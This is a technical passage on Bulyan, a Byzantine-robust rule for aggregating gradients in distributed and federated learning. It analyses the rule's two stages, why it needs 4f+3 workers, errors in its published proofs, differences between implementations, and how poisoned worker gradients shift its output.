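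Existing software works this way. Calicarpa's *Identical*, the documentation of an attack module in a research library, describes a search over the scaling factor that tries 16 values by default. The library's overview, Calicarpa's *Attacks*, lists the computation required as proportional to n·d, the same as for averaging the gradients. That figure can't include running Krum, which requires computation that grows with n²·d, but even with Krum the total is far below 10²⁰.

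El Mhamdi and colleagues remark in the 2018 paper that an unbiased estimate of the gradient is enough, so the attacker may not have to intercept the honest gradients. It can make an estimate by having its own workers calculate honest gradients first and averaging the results. With 18 such workers, the squared error of the average is σ²/18. In the Krum calculation above, this lowers the limit on γ² only slightly, from 18σ² to 17.94σ². The attacker can also estimate σ from these gradients and use it to choose γ with a small safety margin.

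Results for a later attack on Krum suggest that such estimates work in practice. The attack, described in lecture slides from Duke University, also has one scale factor, which the attacker finds by binary search. A neural network trained on MNIST had an error rate of 11% without an attack. The error rate rose to 77% when the attacker knew every worker's contribution, and to 75% when it knew only what its own devices would have computed.

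The larger estimate might apply to an attacker who searches all d dimensions for the most harmful direction. The 2018 experiments show that this search is unnecessary, since changing one coordinate chosen in advance was enough to ruin a model. The recommendation also seems inconsistent with the threat model in the same *AGGREGATHOR* paper, which assumes an adversary with unbounded computing power. In the 2019 slides, El Mhamdi calls the attack "as simple as linear regression on correct gradients".

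Multi-Krum would not necessarily dilute the shift much, either. It can average up to n − f − 2 gradients, which is 19 in the CIFAR-10 setting. The 18 Byzantine copies have the same score, so if one of them is among the best, they all are, which leaves room for only one honest gradient in the average.

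## How Bulyan combines the gradients

Bulyan, which El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in the same paper as the single-coordinate attack, first selects several gradients by distance, as multi-Krum does. It then drops the values in each coordinate that lie far from the rest and averages those that remain.

Bulyan is named after Julian (or Bulyan), count of Ceuta, a Byzantine general in North Africa who was "Byzantine to the Byzantines" because he betrayed the empire.

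### The two stages

Bulyan runs on top of another aggregation rule, the base rule A. Any Byzantine-resilient rule based on distances will do, and El Mhamdi and colleagues used Krum in their experiments. For n gradients, with n at least 4f + 3, the procedure is:

```
Bulyan(V_1, ..., V_n; f, A)

  θ = n − 2f
  β = θ − 2f
  R = {V_1, ..., V_n}      gradients still available
  S = {}                   selection set

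  Stage one
  repeat until S has θ members:
      a = A(R, f)
      X = the gradient in R closest to a
      move X from R to S

  Stage two
  for each coordinate i = 1, ..., d:
      m = median of the θ values in coordinate i of S
      G[i] = average of the β values closest to m

  return G
```

In stage one, Krum and the medoid return one of the gradients they receive, so Bulyan moves that gradient. Brute and the geometric median return a new vector, so Bulyan moves the received gradient closest to it. After θ passes, the server ignores the 2f gradients that remain in R. At most f of these can be Byzantine, so every round wastes the work of at least f honest workers.

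Krum recalculates its scores on every pass. With k gradients left, it scores each by its distances to its k − f − 2 nearest neighbours. If Byzantine workers send identical copies of a gradient, recalculating makes the later copies harder to select. Each time a copy moves to S, the remaining copies lose a neighbour at distance zero, so their scores stay the same, while honest scores fall because they cover fewer neighbours. With 30 honest workers, nine Byzantine ones and every distance at its average, Krum selects the first copy if its shift is at most 1.34σ, but the ninth only if the shift is at most σ. If Krum scored the gradients once and took the best 21, it would select all nine copies at a shift of 1.34σ.

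Stage two works on one coordinate at a time:

median[i] = the value Y[i], with Y in S, that minimises Σ |Z[i] − Y[i]| over all Z in S

M[i] = the β gradients X in S with the smallest |X[i] − median[i]|

G[i] = (1/β) · Σ X[i], over all X in M[i]

The first formula gives the usual median, except that for even θ it gives one of the two middle values instead of their average. S has at least 2f + 3 gradients, and at most f of them are Byzantine, so the median always lies within the range of the honest values.

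With the smallest number of workers permitted for a given f, β is always 3, so Bulyan averages only three values per coordinate, even when that minimum is 39 workers. As with the coordinate-wise median, these values can come from different workers in each coordinate.

### An example with seven workers

For example, a small model with d = 10,000 parameters might be trained by n = 7 workers, of which f = 1 is Byzantine. Every coordinate of an honest gradient has standard deviation s = 1, so σ = 100. The Byzantine worker sends the true gradient with one coordinate changed from 0 to 60.

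Krum adds up the squared distances to 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 neighbours. Two honest gradients are about 20,000 apart in squared distance. The Byzantine gradient is only about 10,000 + 60² = 13,600 from each honest one. The scores are therefore about

Byzantine gradient: 4 × 13,600 = 54,400

honest gradient: 13,600 + 3 × 20,000 = 73,600

Krum selects the gradient with the lowest score, so on its own it would return the Byzantine gradient, and the server would apply the full 60. The attacker could have raised this value to about 100 before the scores became equal.

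In Bulyan, the same gradient is the first to enter the selection set. Four more passes add four honest gradients, which makes θ = 5. (On the last pass only three gradients remain, and Krum's formula leaves no neighbours to count, so the choice between them is arbitrary. This happens only when f = 1.) Suppose the five selected gradients have these values in the attacked coordinate:

−0.8, −0.1, 0.3, 1.1, 60

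The median is 0.3. Since β = 5 − 2 = 3, stage two keeps the three values closest to it (−0.1, 0.3 and 1.1) and returns their average, about 0.43. A plain average of the selection set would have been 12.1.

The attacker still has a small effect. The four honest values alone average 0.125, but the 60 counts as one more value on the high side, which raises the median and pushes −0.8 out of the average, giving 0.43. The size of the attacker's value no longer matters, so a 90 in its place would give the same result.

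### What each stage contributes

Stage one did nothing to stop the attack in this example. *Cronus* (2019), a paper on collaborative learning, notes that Krum has no filter for individual coordinates, which stage two adds.

Stage one helps against small shifts spread across many coordinates. Suppose the Byzantine worker adds 1.5 to every coordinate instead of 60 to one. If the noise is normally distributed, about 13% of honest values lie at least that far from the mean, so the shift is hard to notice in any one coordinate. Without stage one, the shift would raise the median of the seven values by about 0.2 in each coordinate, which adds up to an error of length 20 over the whole model.

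As a whole vector, however, this gradient is farther from the honest gradients than they are from each other. Its squared distance to each honest gradient is about 10,000 + 22,500 = 32,500. Its Krum score is therefore 130,000, against 80,000 for an honest gradient, so Krum does not select it as long as the score includes at least one neighbour.

The protection is limited because a shift of up to about 1 in every coordinate stays within the distance budget and passes. Stage one can help the attacker, since the 2f gradients it discards may all be honest. If nine of 39 workers are Byzantine, their share can rise from 23% of the received gradients to 43% of the selection set.

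### Averaging around the median without stage one

In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) independently proposed averaging around the median as a standalone rule. Their version skips the selection by distance. In each coordinate, it averages the n − f values closest to the median of all n values. With 39 workers and f = 9, it averages 30 values per coordinate, while Bulyan averages three.

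Xie and colleagues consider a wider threat model. The gradients form a table with one row per worker and one column per parameter. In the usual model, the attacker controls up to f entire rows. Xie and colleagues allow up to f corrupted entries in each column, in any rows, so every worker's gradient may be partly corrupted, for example because someone tampers with the data on its way to the server. The usual model is the special case in which all the corrupted entries fall in the same rows.

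Under this wider model, no rule that returns one of its inputs, such as Krum or the medoid, is resilient. In the proof, the attacker corrupts the first worker's gradient in the first coordinate, the second worker's in the second coordinate, and so on. Each coordinate is corrupted for at most one worker, but every gradient has a corrupted coordinate, so whichever gradient the rule returns can be arbitrarily wrong in that coordinate.

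The theorem does not apply to Bulyan because Bulyan builds its output from several gradients. In the example from the proof, stage one would fill the selection set with corrupted gradients, but each coordinate would have at most one bad value, which stage two would drop.

Xie and colleagues tested several aggregation rules on MNIST with 20 workers. In one experiment, for each of the first 1,000 coordinates, they flipped four bits in one of the 20 received numbers. Only the coordinate-wise median and averaging around the median withstood this. Krum and multi-Krum got stuck at bad solutions for every setting of f they tried, up to the maximum of 8.

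Another experiment split the parameters among 20 servers and attacked one server. Each value that this server received had a 0.05% chance of being multiplied by −10²⁰. Only the same two rules withstood the attack, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A third attack shows why averaging around the median can be better than returning the median itself. Six of the 20 workers sent the negative sum of all the correct gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. Averaging around the median performed as well as it would have without an attack, while the coordinate-wise median converged to a bad solution. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the median's larger variance, but bias probably contributed. Six extreme values on one side move the median of 20 towards them by about half the standard deviation of the honest values. Dropping the six values farthest from the median removes all the attackers' values and leaves the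 exact average of the 14 honest ones.

These results raise the question of whether Bulyan needs stage one at all. A convergence guarantee does not require it, since Xie and colleagues prove (α, f)-resilience for averaging around the median alone, as long as

√(10(n − f)) · σ < ‖g‖

With 39 workers and f = 9, the true gradient must be 17.3 times as large as the honest noise. Krum's condition, which Bulyan inherits when Krum is its base rule, requires a factor of 18.3, while the coordinate-wise median requires only 5.5. The argument for stage one is therefore that it limits shifts spread over many coordinates.

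### The original tests

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan against their own attack with 30 honest workers and nine Byzantine ones, the most Bulyan can tolerate out of 39. They used the same two image classifiers as in the earlier experiments, with mini-batches of 83 images for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained each model by averaging only the honest gradients.

| Model | Initial learning rate | Krum and medoid | Bulyan |
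|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 epochs | 1 | Ended with an ineffective model | As accurate as the honest average |
| MNIST, 500 epochs | 0.2 | Survived, but learned far too slowly | As accurate as the honest average |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 epochs | 0.25 | Suffered from the attack | Unaffected |

Krum still failed on MNIST at the higher learning rate, even though about a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, down from nearly half in the earlier tests. At a learning rate of 0.2, Krum withstood the attack, but El Mhamdi and colleagues call the resulting training "uselessly slower".

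The difference arises partly because attackers can shift Krum's update much further than Bulyan's. With nine colluding workers, the distance budget allows a shift of 1.34σ in Krum's update, which is about 380 standard deviations of a single coordinate on MNIST and 1,340 on CIFAR-10. In Bulyan, even if all nine poisoned gradients entered the selection set of 21, they would move the attacked coordinate by only about one standard deviation, because the median would then be one of the highest honest values instead of a typical one.

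The tests provide less evidence about whether Bulyan needs both stages. They included only the attack that Bulyan was designed to stop, and they did not compare Bulyan with the coordinate-wise median or with averaging around the median alone. Either method would probably also have removed the attack's concentrated shift, so the results support stage two much more than stage one.

### Different rules under the same name

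Some results published for "Bulyan" come from a different algorithm. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) defines Bulyan as the plain average of the five updates with the lowest Krum scores. This version has no coordinate stage and is in effect multi-Krum. In the seven-worker example, it would return 12.1 instead of 0.43.

The mix-up affects comparisons even without malicious clients. In one such comparison on CIFAR-10, the version that García-Márquez and colleagues tested reached about 81% accuracy, compared with 84% for Krum and 97% for averaging. A reader could easily take the lower accuracy as the effect of using Bulyan, which they did not measure. Not all recent papers make this mistake. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages as in the original.

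*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) differs in a smaller way, describing stage two as a trimmed mean. A trimmed mean drops the same number of values from each end, while Bulyan drops the 2f values farthest from the median, even if they are all on one side. In the example, both methods drop −0.8 and 60 and return 0.43. If the 1.1 were 2.5, the trimmed mean would return 0.9 and Bulyan would return −0.2.

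Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan* (2025) shows that Flower, a framework for federated learning, implements stage two faithfully and does not combine the updates if fewer than 4f + 3 clients reply. But its default selection function, in Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), scores all the updates once and takes the best θ, so it loses the small advantage that repeated selection has against identical copies.

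Flower sets f to zero by default, which is a bigger risk for its users. Both θ and β then equal n, so Bulyan returns the plain average of all the updates, which a single malicious client can control.

In the FedSecurity benchmark, *bulyan_defense.py* repeats the selection but changes the Krum score. It adds up plain distances instead of squared ones and counts up to k − f neighbours instead of k − f − 2. With f = 1, the sum covers all the other gradients, so the base rule is the medoid, not Krum. Stage two averages β − 1 values, one fewer than in the original. For the five values in the example, it would return 0.1.

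An implementation must also handle infinity and NaN, the code for an undefined result, because a malicious worker can send either one and a distance calculated from it may be undefined. Damaskinos and colleagues built support for these values into their version of Bulyan and call this support crucial against real attackers.

Bulyan's inventors, El-Mhamdi and colleagues, made a more consequential change in a later variant, multi-Bulyan. On each pass, they still move the gradient with the lowest Krum score to the selection set, but they also store an average of the k − f − 2 gradients with the lowest scores. They calculate the median from the selected gradients, then average the values around it from the stored averages, so the update draws on more workers and has less noise. They also lower θ to n − 2f − 2.

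As written, their pseudocode seems to give back part of the attacker's margin this way. A poisoned gradient that never has the lowest score stays available on every pass, and if its score is low enough, it enters every stored average. With seven workers and f = 1, multi-Bulyan makes three passes and averages four, three and two gradients. An attacker could choose a shift of about 100, where the poisoned gradient scores about the same as the honest ones, and adjust it so that the gradient enters all three averages but never has the lowest score. The averages would then be shifted by about 25, 33 and 50. The median would still be an honest value, but β is 1 here, so the server would use the stored value closest to the median, which is off by about 25. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' accuracy tests could not have revealed this, because all the workers in them were honest.

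## Why Bulyan needs four workers per faulty one, plus three

Bulyan tolerates f Byzantine workers only if there are at least 4f + 3 workers in total. Krum needs 2f + 3 and the coordinate-wise median 2f + 1, so Bulyan needs about twice as many workers to withstand the same number of attackers. The 4f + 3 requirement comes from the number of gradients that Bulyan's two stages use up.

### Counting the gradients

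All f Byzantine gradients may end up in the selection set. To keep the median of each coordinate within the range of the honest values, the set also needs at least f + 1 honest gradients, which makes 2f + 1. Stage two then discards 2f values per coordinate, so 2f + 1 is also the smallest number that leaves a value to return. Both counts give

θ ≥ 2f + 1

Stage one fills the set by running Krum once per gradient. Each pass removes one gradient, so the last of the θ passes has n − θ + 1 to choose from. Krum's guarantee needs 2f + 3 on that pass too, because all f Byzantine gradients may still be among those that remain:

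n − θ + 1 ≥ 2f + 3, which means θ ≤ n − 2f − 2

A θ that satisfies both conditions exists only if 2f + 1 ≤ n − 2f − 2, or

n ≥ 4f + 3

When Krum makes its last choice, at least 2f gradients have already moved to the selection set, and 2f + 3 must still be available.

The "plus three" comes from Krum. The same count gives n ≥ 4f + 1 for a base rule that needs only 2f + 1 gradients, such as Brute, but El Mhamdi and colleagues require 4f + 3 whatever the base rule.

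### Two passes too many

The 2018 paper sets θ = n − 2f, two more than this calculation allows. It states that 4f + 3 workers ensure a quorum of 2f + 3 "for each use of A", where A is the base rule. This holds for every pass except the last two, which have only 2f + 2 and 2f + 1 gradients to choose from. Adding workers does not help, because θ grows with n, leaving the last two passes with the same number of gradients.

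With 39 workers and f = 9, for example, the original version makes 21 passes. In the last pass, 19 gradients remain, and Krum scores each by its distances to its 19 − 9 − 2 = 8 nearest neighbours. If the nine Byzantine workers sent identical gradients and none has yet entered the selection set, each has eight others at distance zero. Each therefore scores zero, and Krum selects one of them, however far it lies from the honest gradients. One pass earlier, Krum uses nine neighbours, at least one of which must be honest, so it would not select a distant Byzantine gradient.

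This flaw probably matters little in practice, because it lets one arbitrary gradient into a set of 21 and stage two discards extreme values. It does matter for the proof that Bulyan inherits Krum's (α, f)-resilience, which assumes that every selected gradient comes from running the base rule on at least 2f + 2 gradients. The last pass has only 2f + 1, and Krum itself requires 2f + 3.

The later multi-Bulyan uses a smaller θ, n − 2f − 2, which leaves Krum the 2f + 3 gradients it needs on every pass. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not explain the change, and their proof still refers to n − 2f iterations. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, which shares two authors with the 2018 Bulyan paper, also uses the smaller value and cites that paper for it, without mentioning that the original value was different.

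*LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026), an independent paper, does give an explanation: it reduces θ by two so that every pass still scores more than 2f + 2 clients, "as Krum's score needs". It adds that an extended version of the Krum paper sets a slightly stricter condition for repeated selection, requiring more than 2f + 2 gradients to remain after the last pass. Under that condition, θ could be at most n − 2f − 3, and Bulyan would need 4f + 4 workers.

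The table compares the two versions at the largest f that each number of workers allows.

| Workers n | Largest f | Share f/n | Original θ = n − 2f | Original β | Later θ = n − 2f − 2 | Later β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 39 | 9 | 23% | 21 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| 51 | 12 | 24% | 27 | 3 | 25 | 1 |
| 103 | 25 | 24% | 53 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

β is the same in every row because each n is exactly 4f + 3. At this minimum, the later version keeps one value per coordinate, the one closest to the median, which is the median itself. Bulyan then amounts to the coordinate-wise median of 2f + 1 gradients that Krum has selected. With more workers than the minimum, the difference between the versions fades. For 39 workers and f = 4, the original averages 23 values per coordinate and the later version 21.

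Both versions remain in use, so two papers that report Bulyan results with the same n and f may have run slightly different rules. *SparseFed* (2021), for example, implements the original θ.

### What the extra workers buy

Bulyan can tolerate just under a quarter of workers being Byzantine, while Krum and the coordinate-wise median can tolerate just under half. With 39 workers, Bulyan can tolerate up to 9 Byzantine workers, Krum 18 and the median 19. Bulyan would need 75 workers to tolerate 18.

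Bulyan needs more workers than Krum but allows attackers a much smaller shift. With nine attackers, Krum needs at least 21 workers. At that minimum, the averaged distances used earlier allow a shift of 3σ, which is 3,000 standard deviations of a single coordinate in a model with a million parameters. With 39 workers, the minimum for Bulyan, the shifts given earlier are 1,340 standard deviations for Krum and about one for Bulyan.

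Bulyan compares less favourably with the coordinate-wise median. If nine of 39 workers send extreme values on the same side, the median becomes the 20th of the 30 honest values in order, about 0.4 standard deviations from their mean. The median therefore limits a concentrated shift at least as well as Bulyan does, although it lacks Bulyan's check on whole vectors. It also needs only 19 workers to have any guarantee against nine attackers.

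*Garfield* (2020), a paper on a system for Byzantine-robust training, recommends Bulyan for models with millions of parameters and a strong adversary. It also notes that all these rules need more machines in an asynchronous system, where the server cannot tell a slow worker from one that will never answer. If a rule needs q gradients, the system needs q + f machines, so that q replies arrive even if f workers stay silent. Bulyan therefore needs 5f + 3 machines, which is 48 instead of 39 for f = 9.

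### Setting f too low

Both θ and β depend on the f that the user declares. If there are more attackers than declared, stage two may run out of honest values and have to include some from attackers.

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López et al., 2022) tested Bulyan with f = 1 and f = 5 against different numbers of attackers. In the most damaging attack, the malicious clients sent random model weights, scaled up to replace the shared model. The table shows percentage accuracy on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Each dataset has ten classes, so guessing gives about 10%.

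| Attackers | Digits, f = 1 | Digits, f = 5 | Clothing, f = 1 | Clothing, f = 5 | CIFAR-10, f = 1 | CIFAR-10, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 30 | 95.9 | 93.7 | 9.9 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 5 of 30 | 9.9 | 93.7 | 10.0 | 86.9 | 9.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 of 50 | 9.9 | 95.1 | 9.9 | 87.4 | 9.9 | 85.1 |

With f = 1 and five or more attackers, Bulyan did no better than plain averaging, which also fell to about 10%. This happened because, with 30 clients and f = 1, the original Bulyan averages β = 26 values per coordinate. If five clients are malicious, only 25 values are honest, so every average includes at least one malicious value, and a large enough value ruins the average. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, at least six of the 46 averaged values are malicious.

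The runs with f = 5 and ten attackers survived even though f was only half the true number. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe their Bulyan as a filter that drops 2f clients and combines the rest, so f = 5 was just enough to drop all ten. The original version would have averaged 30 of the 50 values, and there were 40 honest ones. Bulyan can therefore withstand a crude attack by more than f workers, but its guarantee does not cover this. (The survey's description of the experiment gives the higher setting as f = 2, but its results tables say 5. Dropping four clients could not have removed ten attackers, so 5 is probably right.)

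One failure in the table has no such explanation. On the clothing pictures, Bulyan failed against a single attacker even though f was correctly declared as 1.

Weaker attacks did less damage but followed the same pattern. When 10 of 50 clients trained on randomly changed labels, accuracy on the digits was 58.0% with f = 1 and 95.1% with f = 5.

The theoretical guarantees also no longer apply once the attackers outnumber f. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove that for any declared number f̂, some rule that satisfies the (f, κ)-robustness criterion for f̂ has unbounded error when the true number of attackers is larger. Their example is the trimmed mean: if f̂ + 1 attackers send enormous values, one remains after trimming.

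### Setting f too high

Declaring too many attackers does much less harm. In the survey's runs with one attacker, setting f to 5 instead of 1 lowered accuracy on the digits by about two percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference or improved accuracy.

It does have a cost in the worst case. For the rules that Chen and colleagues study, with f̂ declared and f actual attackers, the error coefficient κ cannot be smaller than

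f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

With 39 workers and four attackers, the lower bound is 0.13 if the user declares four attackers and 0.35 if the user declares nine. Krum with a preliminary averaging step comes within a constant factor of this bound, so a better rule could not avoid the trade-off. The trade-off arises because a rule prepared for nine attackers must allow for any nine gradients being malicious, even if most of those nine are honest.

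Bulyan leaves less room than other rules to set f high as a precaution, because f cannot exceed (n − 3)/4. With 30 clients, the highest f with a guarantee is 6. At f = 7, the original version still runs because β is 2, but the guarantee no longer holds. At f = 8, β is negative and the calculation fails. As a baseline, *FedGuard* (2025) uses a version of Bulyan that selects n − f updates when more than half the clients are malicious. This version still runs, but the updates it selects can all be malicious.

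The coordinate-wise median avoids the problem because the user doesn't have to set f, the assumed number of attackers. It tolerates any number of attackers as long as they are fewer than half the workers.

### Groups that are too small

Bulyan needs seven workers to tolerate even one attacker, 11 for two and 15 for three, so the collaborations of four and six hospitals that Malkani studied could not use it with any guarantee. In federated learning, the requirement also applies to the clients in each round, which may be a small sample of all clients.

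*SpectralKrum* notes that small groups may not meet the requirement, and its experiments are an example. The server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, but the main comparison has two attackers, for which Bulyan would need 11 clients. The paper does not state which f the server declared for Bulyan. If it was 2, the original version would have averaged two values per coordinate, and the later version would have had none left to average. Bulyan's low scores in this comparison are therefore weak evidence of how well it works when its requirement holds.

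Tijani and colleagues meet Bulyan's requirement by giving it 12 clients per round, while every other rule gets 10. They want Bulyan to average at least two values per coordinate, which takes 4f + 4 clients with their θ. The extra clients make the comparison slightly uneven.

In the experiments in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, three or six of the 15 workers were attackers, but Bulyan was tested only with three. The paper attributes this to the amount of computation Bulyan requires, but six attackers would also have required 27 workers. With three attackers, Bulyan had exactly the minimum number of workers and kept a single value per coordinate. It was still the most accurate of the four rules tested in one of the harder settings with three attackers, so Bulyan can be useful even at the minimum.

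Grouping workers makes the requirement harder to meet. In *DETOX* (2019), the workers in each group compute the same gradient, and the server takes a majority vote within each group before applying Bulyan to the winners. Bulyan then needs 4f + 3 groups, where f is the number of groups with a wrong result. Tolerating two such groups takes 11 groups, or 33 workers if each group has three. In return, a single malicious worker can no longer corrupt its group's result.

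When the server samples clients at random, the number of attackers varies from round to round and can exceed f. Suppose 15 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 11 per round, with f = 2. A round includes 1.65 attackers on average, but about one round in five includes three or more. If the server instead draws 51 clients and sets f = 12, the number of attackers exceeds f in well under 1% of rounds.

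## What the one-over-root-d guarantee proves

In return for its extra workers, Bulyan offers a guarantee for each coordinate separately. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe it in their abstract as reducing the attacker's leeway to "a narrow O(1/√d) bound". The formal statement is Proposition 2 of the 2018 paper. For every coordinate j and every honest worker k,

E|Bu[j] − g_k[j]| = O(σ/√d)

Here Bu is Bulyan's output, g_k is the gradient that worker k sends, and O(σ/√d) means at most a constant times σ/√d. The constant may depend on the number of workers but not on d.

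### The published proof

The proof considers one coordinate and any value b that stage two includes in its average there. It goes like this:

1. Stage two keeps the β = θ − 2f values closest to the median, so 2f selected values lie at least as far from the median as b does.
2. At least f of these 2f values lie on each side of the median.
3. Therefore some honest worker l has a value at or below b, and some honest worker r has a value at or above it.
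4. The distance from b to any honest value is therefore no larger than the distance between some two honest values.
5. Two honest gradients are O(σ) apart as whole vectors. Dividing by √d gives O(σ/√d) for one coordinate.

Step 3 follows from step 2. If b is Byzantine, at most f − 1 of the other values are Byzantine, so any f values on one side of b include an honest one. If b is honest, it can serve as both bounds. In step 4, the paper mistakenly swaps l and r in two of its three cases, which is easy to correct.

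Step 2 is wrong, however, because all 2f discarded values can lie on the same side. Suppose f = 1 and the selection set contains the attacker's value −1 and the honest values −0.9, 0, 1.5 and 2. The median is 0, and the three values closest to it are 0, −0.9 and −1. Stage two discards 1.5 and 2, both on the right, and returns −0.63. If the two honest gradients that stage one left out have the values 0.3 and 0.8, no honest value lies below the attacker's, and the six honest values average 0.62.

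### Repairing the bound

The bound can be proved without step 2. If b is Byzantine, at most f − 1 of the 2f discarded values are Byzantine too, so at least f + 1 are honest. Each of these lies at least as far from the median as b. Let R be the distance between the lowest and the highest honest value in the coordinate. The median lies within the honest range, so b is at most R from the median, and the median is at most R from any honest value. Therefore

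|b − g_k[j]| ≤ 2R

An honest b also satisfies this, and so does the average of all β values. In the example, R is 2.9, and the output is 2.63 away from the farthest honest value.

The remaining question is how large R is. The published proof treats l and r as if they were two honest workers picked at random, but their positions determine which workers they are. With normal noise, two random honest values differ by 1.13s on average, while the lowest and highest of 30 differ by about 4.1s. For any noise distribution, R² is at most twice the sum of the squared honest errors, and this gives

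E|Bu[j] − g_k[j]| ≤ 2√(2(n − f)) · s_j

With 30 honest workers, the right-hand side is 15.5 standard deviations, or 8.2 if the noise is normal and the calculation uses the exact average of R. The order of the bound still holds, but its constant grows with the number of workers. These figures are for the worst case; in the single-coordinate attack discussed earlier, nine poisoned gradients moved Bulyan's output by only about one standard deviation.

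### Coordinates with different spreads

Dividing by √d in step 5 assumes that all coordinates have the same spread. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and the standard deviation s is 1 in every coordinate except one, where it is 50. Then σ is about 112 and σ/√d is about 1.1. In the noisy coordinate, two honest gradients differ by 56 on average if the noise is normal, so no output can be within about 1 of all of them.

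The repaired bound avoids this problem because it uses s_j, the standard deviation of coordinate j, and never divides by √d. It is also stricter for coordinates with little noise, which is useful because an attacker gains the most against Krum, measured in standard deviations, by targeting them.

### One standard deviation in every coordinate

If every coordinate has the same spread s, then σ = s√d, so the bound σ/√d equals s, the ordinary noise in one coordinate, whatever the model's size. If a model grows from 10,000 parameters to a million and s stays at 1, σ and √d both rise from 100 to 1,000, and the bound stays at 1. The bound shrinks only if each coordinate becomes less noisy, in which case the honest gradients also move closer together.

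Bulyan is still a large improvement over Krum against a shift concentrated in one coordinate. In a model with a million parameters, Krum can let through a shift of more than 1,000 times s in that coordinate, while Bulyan limits it to a few times s.

But the guarantee applies to each coordinate separately, so it allows a shift of about s in every coordinate at once. The total length of that shift is s√d = σ, the same as the concentrated shift that Bulyan prevents. Stage one does not reduce the total either, because the distance budget is also about σ. Proposition 2 therefore limits how concentrated the attacker's shift can be much more than it limits the shift's length.

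The danger of the remaining shift depends on the size of the true gradient. If the true gradient has length 100 and σ is 1,000, a typical coordinate is 0.1, but the attacker may be able to shift it by about 1. That is enough to reverse the direction of the update in most coordinates, and later attacks on Bulyan exploit this.

Proposition 2 doesn't rule out such a bias because it compares the output with individual honest gradients, which are themselves noisy. Assuming normal noise, a rule that always returned the true gradient would still differ from an honest gradient by 0.80s on average in each coordinate. A rule that added s to every coordinate of the true gradient would differ by 1.17s. Both distances are of order s, so both rules satisfy the proposition, even though the second rule's output is 1,000 times s away from the true gradient in a model with a million parameters.

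### The comparison with robust statistics

Statisticians usually measure the error of the whole vector. By that measure, Choudhary and colleagues give a worst-case error of order √(εd) for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, where ε is the share of corrupted vectors.

The √ε arises because a limit on variance still allows some extreme values. If a share ε of the values in one coordinate lies 1/√ε standard deviations from the rest, those values add about ε · (1/ε) = 1 to the variance, so they can pass for ordinary, if uneven, noise. They move the average by ε · (1/√ε) = √ε standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, attackers can shift the average less without standing out, because such noise produces few extreme values. The median's bias of about 0.4s per coordinate, given earlier for nine of 39 workers, amounts to a Euclidean distance of 400s over a million parameters.

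In the notation used here, √(εd) · s equals √ε · σ. Proposition 2 allows an error with the same dependence on dimension, but that error does not shrink when there are fewer attackers. With one Byzantine worker out of 39, √ε is 0.16, but the proposition still allows an error of order s.

Proposition 2 is also not specific to Bulyan, since its guarantee holds for the coordinate-wise median too. The repaired proof uses only the fact that Byzantine values are a minority of the selection set, so it would work for any set with enough honest gradients, however the server chose it. The constant is even smaller for the coordinate-wise median of all n gradients, which always lies within the honest range and is therefore at most R, instead of 2R, from any honest value.

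A rule can do better by examining directions that combine many coordinates. Some estimators that do this avoid the factor √d in their worst-case error, and *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one whose running time is nearly proportional to n·d.

### Weak and strong resilience

In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues turned the per-coordinate bound into a formal standard. Weak resilience requires only that training converges. A rule is **strongly Byzantine resilient** if, in addition, each coordinate of its output is within an expected distance of O(1/√d) from the same coordinate of some honest gradient.

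Strong resilience requires the output to be close to at least one honest gradient in each coordinate, whereas Proposition 2 guarantees that it is close to all of them. The difference matters little because two honest values are only about s apart.

The missing σ matters more. In the 2019 paper, σ is the spread in one coordinate, so the total variance is dσ². If σ stays fixed as the model grows, Proposition 2 gives a constant bound instead of one that falls as 1/√d. The definition matches the proposition only if its distances are measured in units of the total noise.

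El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduce strong resilience to keep training away from bad optima, but the definition places no condition on the quality of the final model. In the two-valley function discussed earlier, a shift of 0.1 was enough to hold the model at a poor point. That function has a single parameter, so σ/√d equals σ, and a strongly resilient rule could allow such a shift if the honest noise were of similar size.

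They also conclude that multi-Bulyan is more robust than the coordinate-wise median. The definition of strong resilience does not support that ranking, since the median has the same kind of coordinate bound and its own convergence guarantee. Bulyan's advantage over the median would have to come from stage one, which can reject some shifts spread over many coordinates, but strong resilience does not measure that filtering.

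It is also doubtful whether multi-Bulyan meets the definition. El-Mhamdi and colleagues take the coordinate bound from the 2018 paper, but that bound does not cover the averages multi-Bulyan stores. In the seven-worker example, those averages could be off by a quarter of σ in one coordinate.

### Does Bulyan inherit the base rule's resilience?

A bound on each coordinate does not by itself show that training converges, so the 2018 paper relies on Corollary 1, which states that Bulyan is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if its base rule A is. The argument is that every selected gradient comes from a run of A and therefore lies, on average, within a cone of angle α around the true gradient, and an average of vectors in the cone is also in the cone.

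But Bulyan averages each coordinate separately, using β values that often come from different workers for different coordinates. Suppose two selected gradients have errors of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each is at distance 1 from the true gradient. Taking the first coordinate from the first gradient and the second coordinate from the second gives an error of (1, 1), which has length 1.41. In general, if every selected gradient is within ρ of the true gradient, Bulyan's output must be within √(θ/β)·ρ of it. For 39 workers and f = 9, that bound is 2.6ρ.

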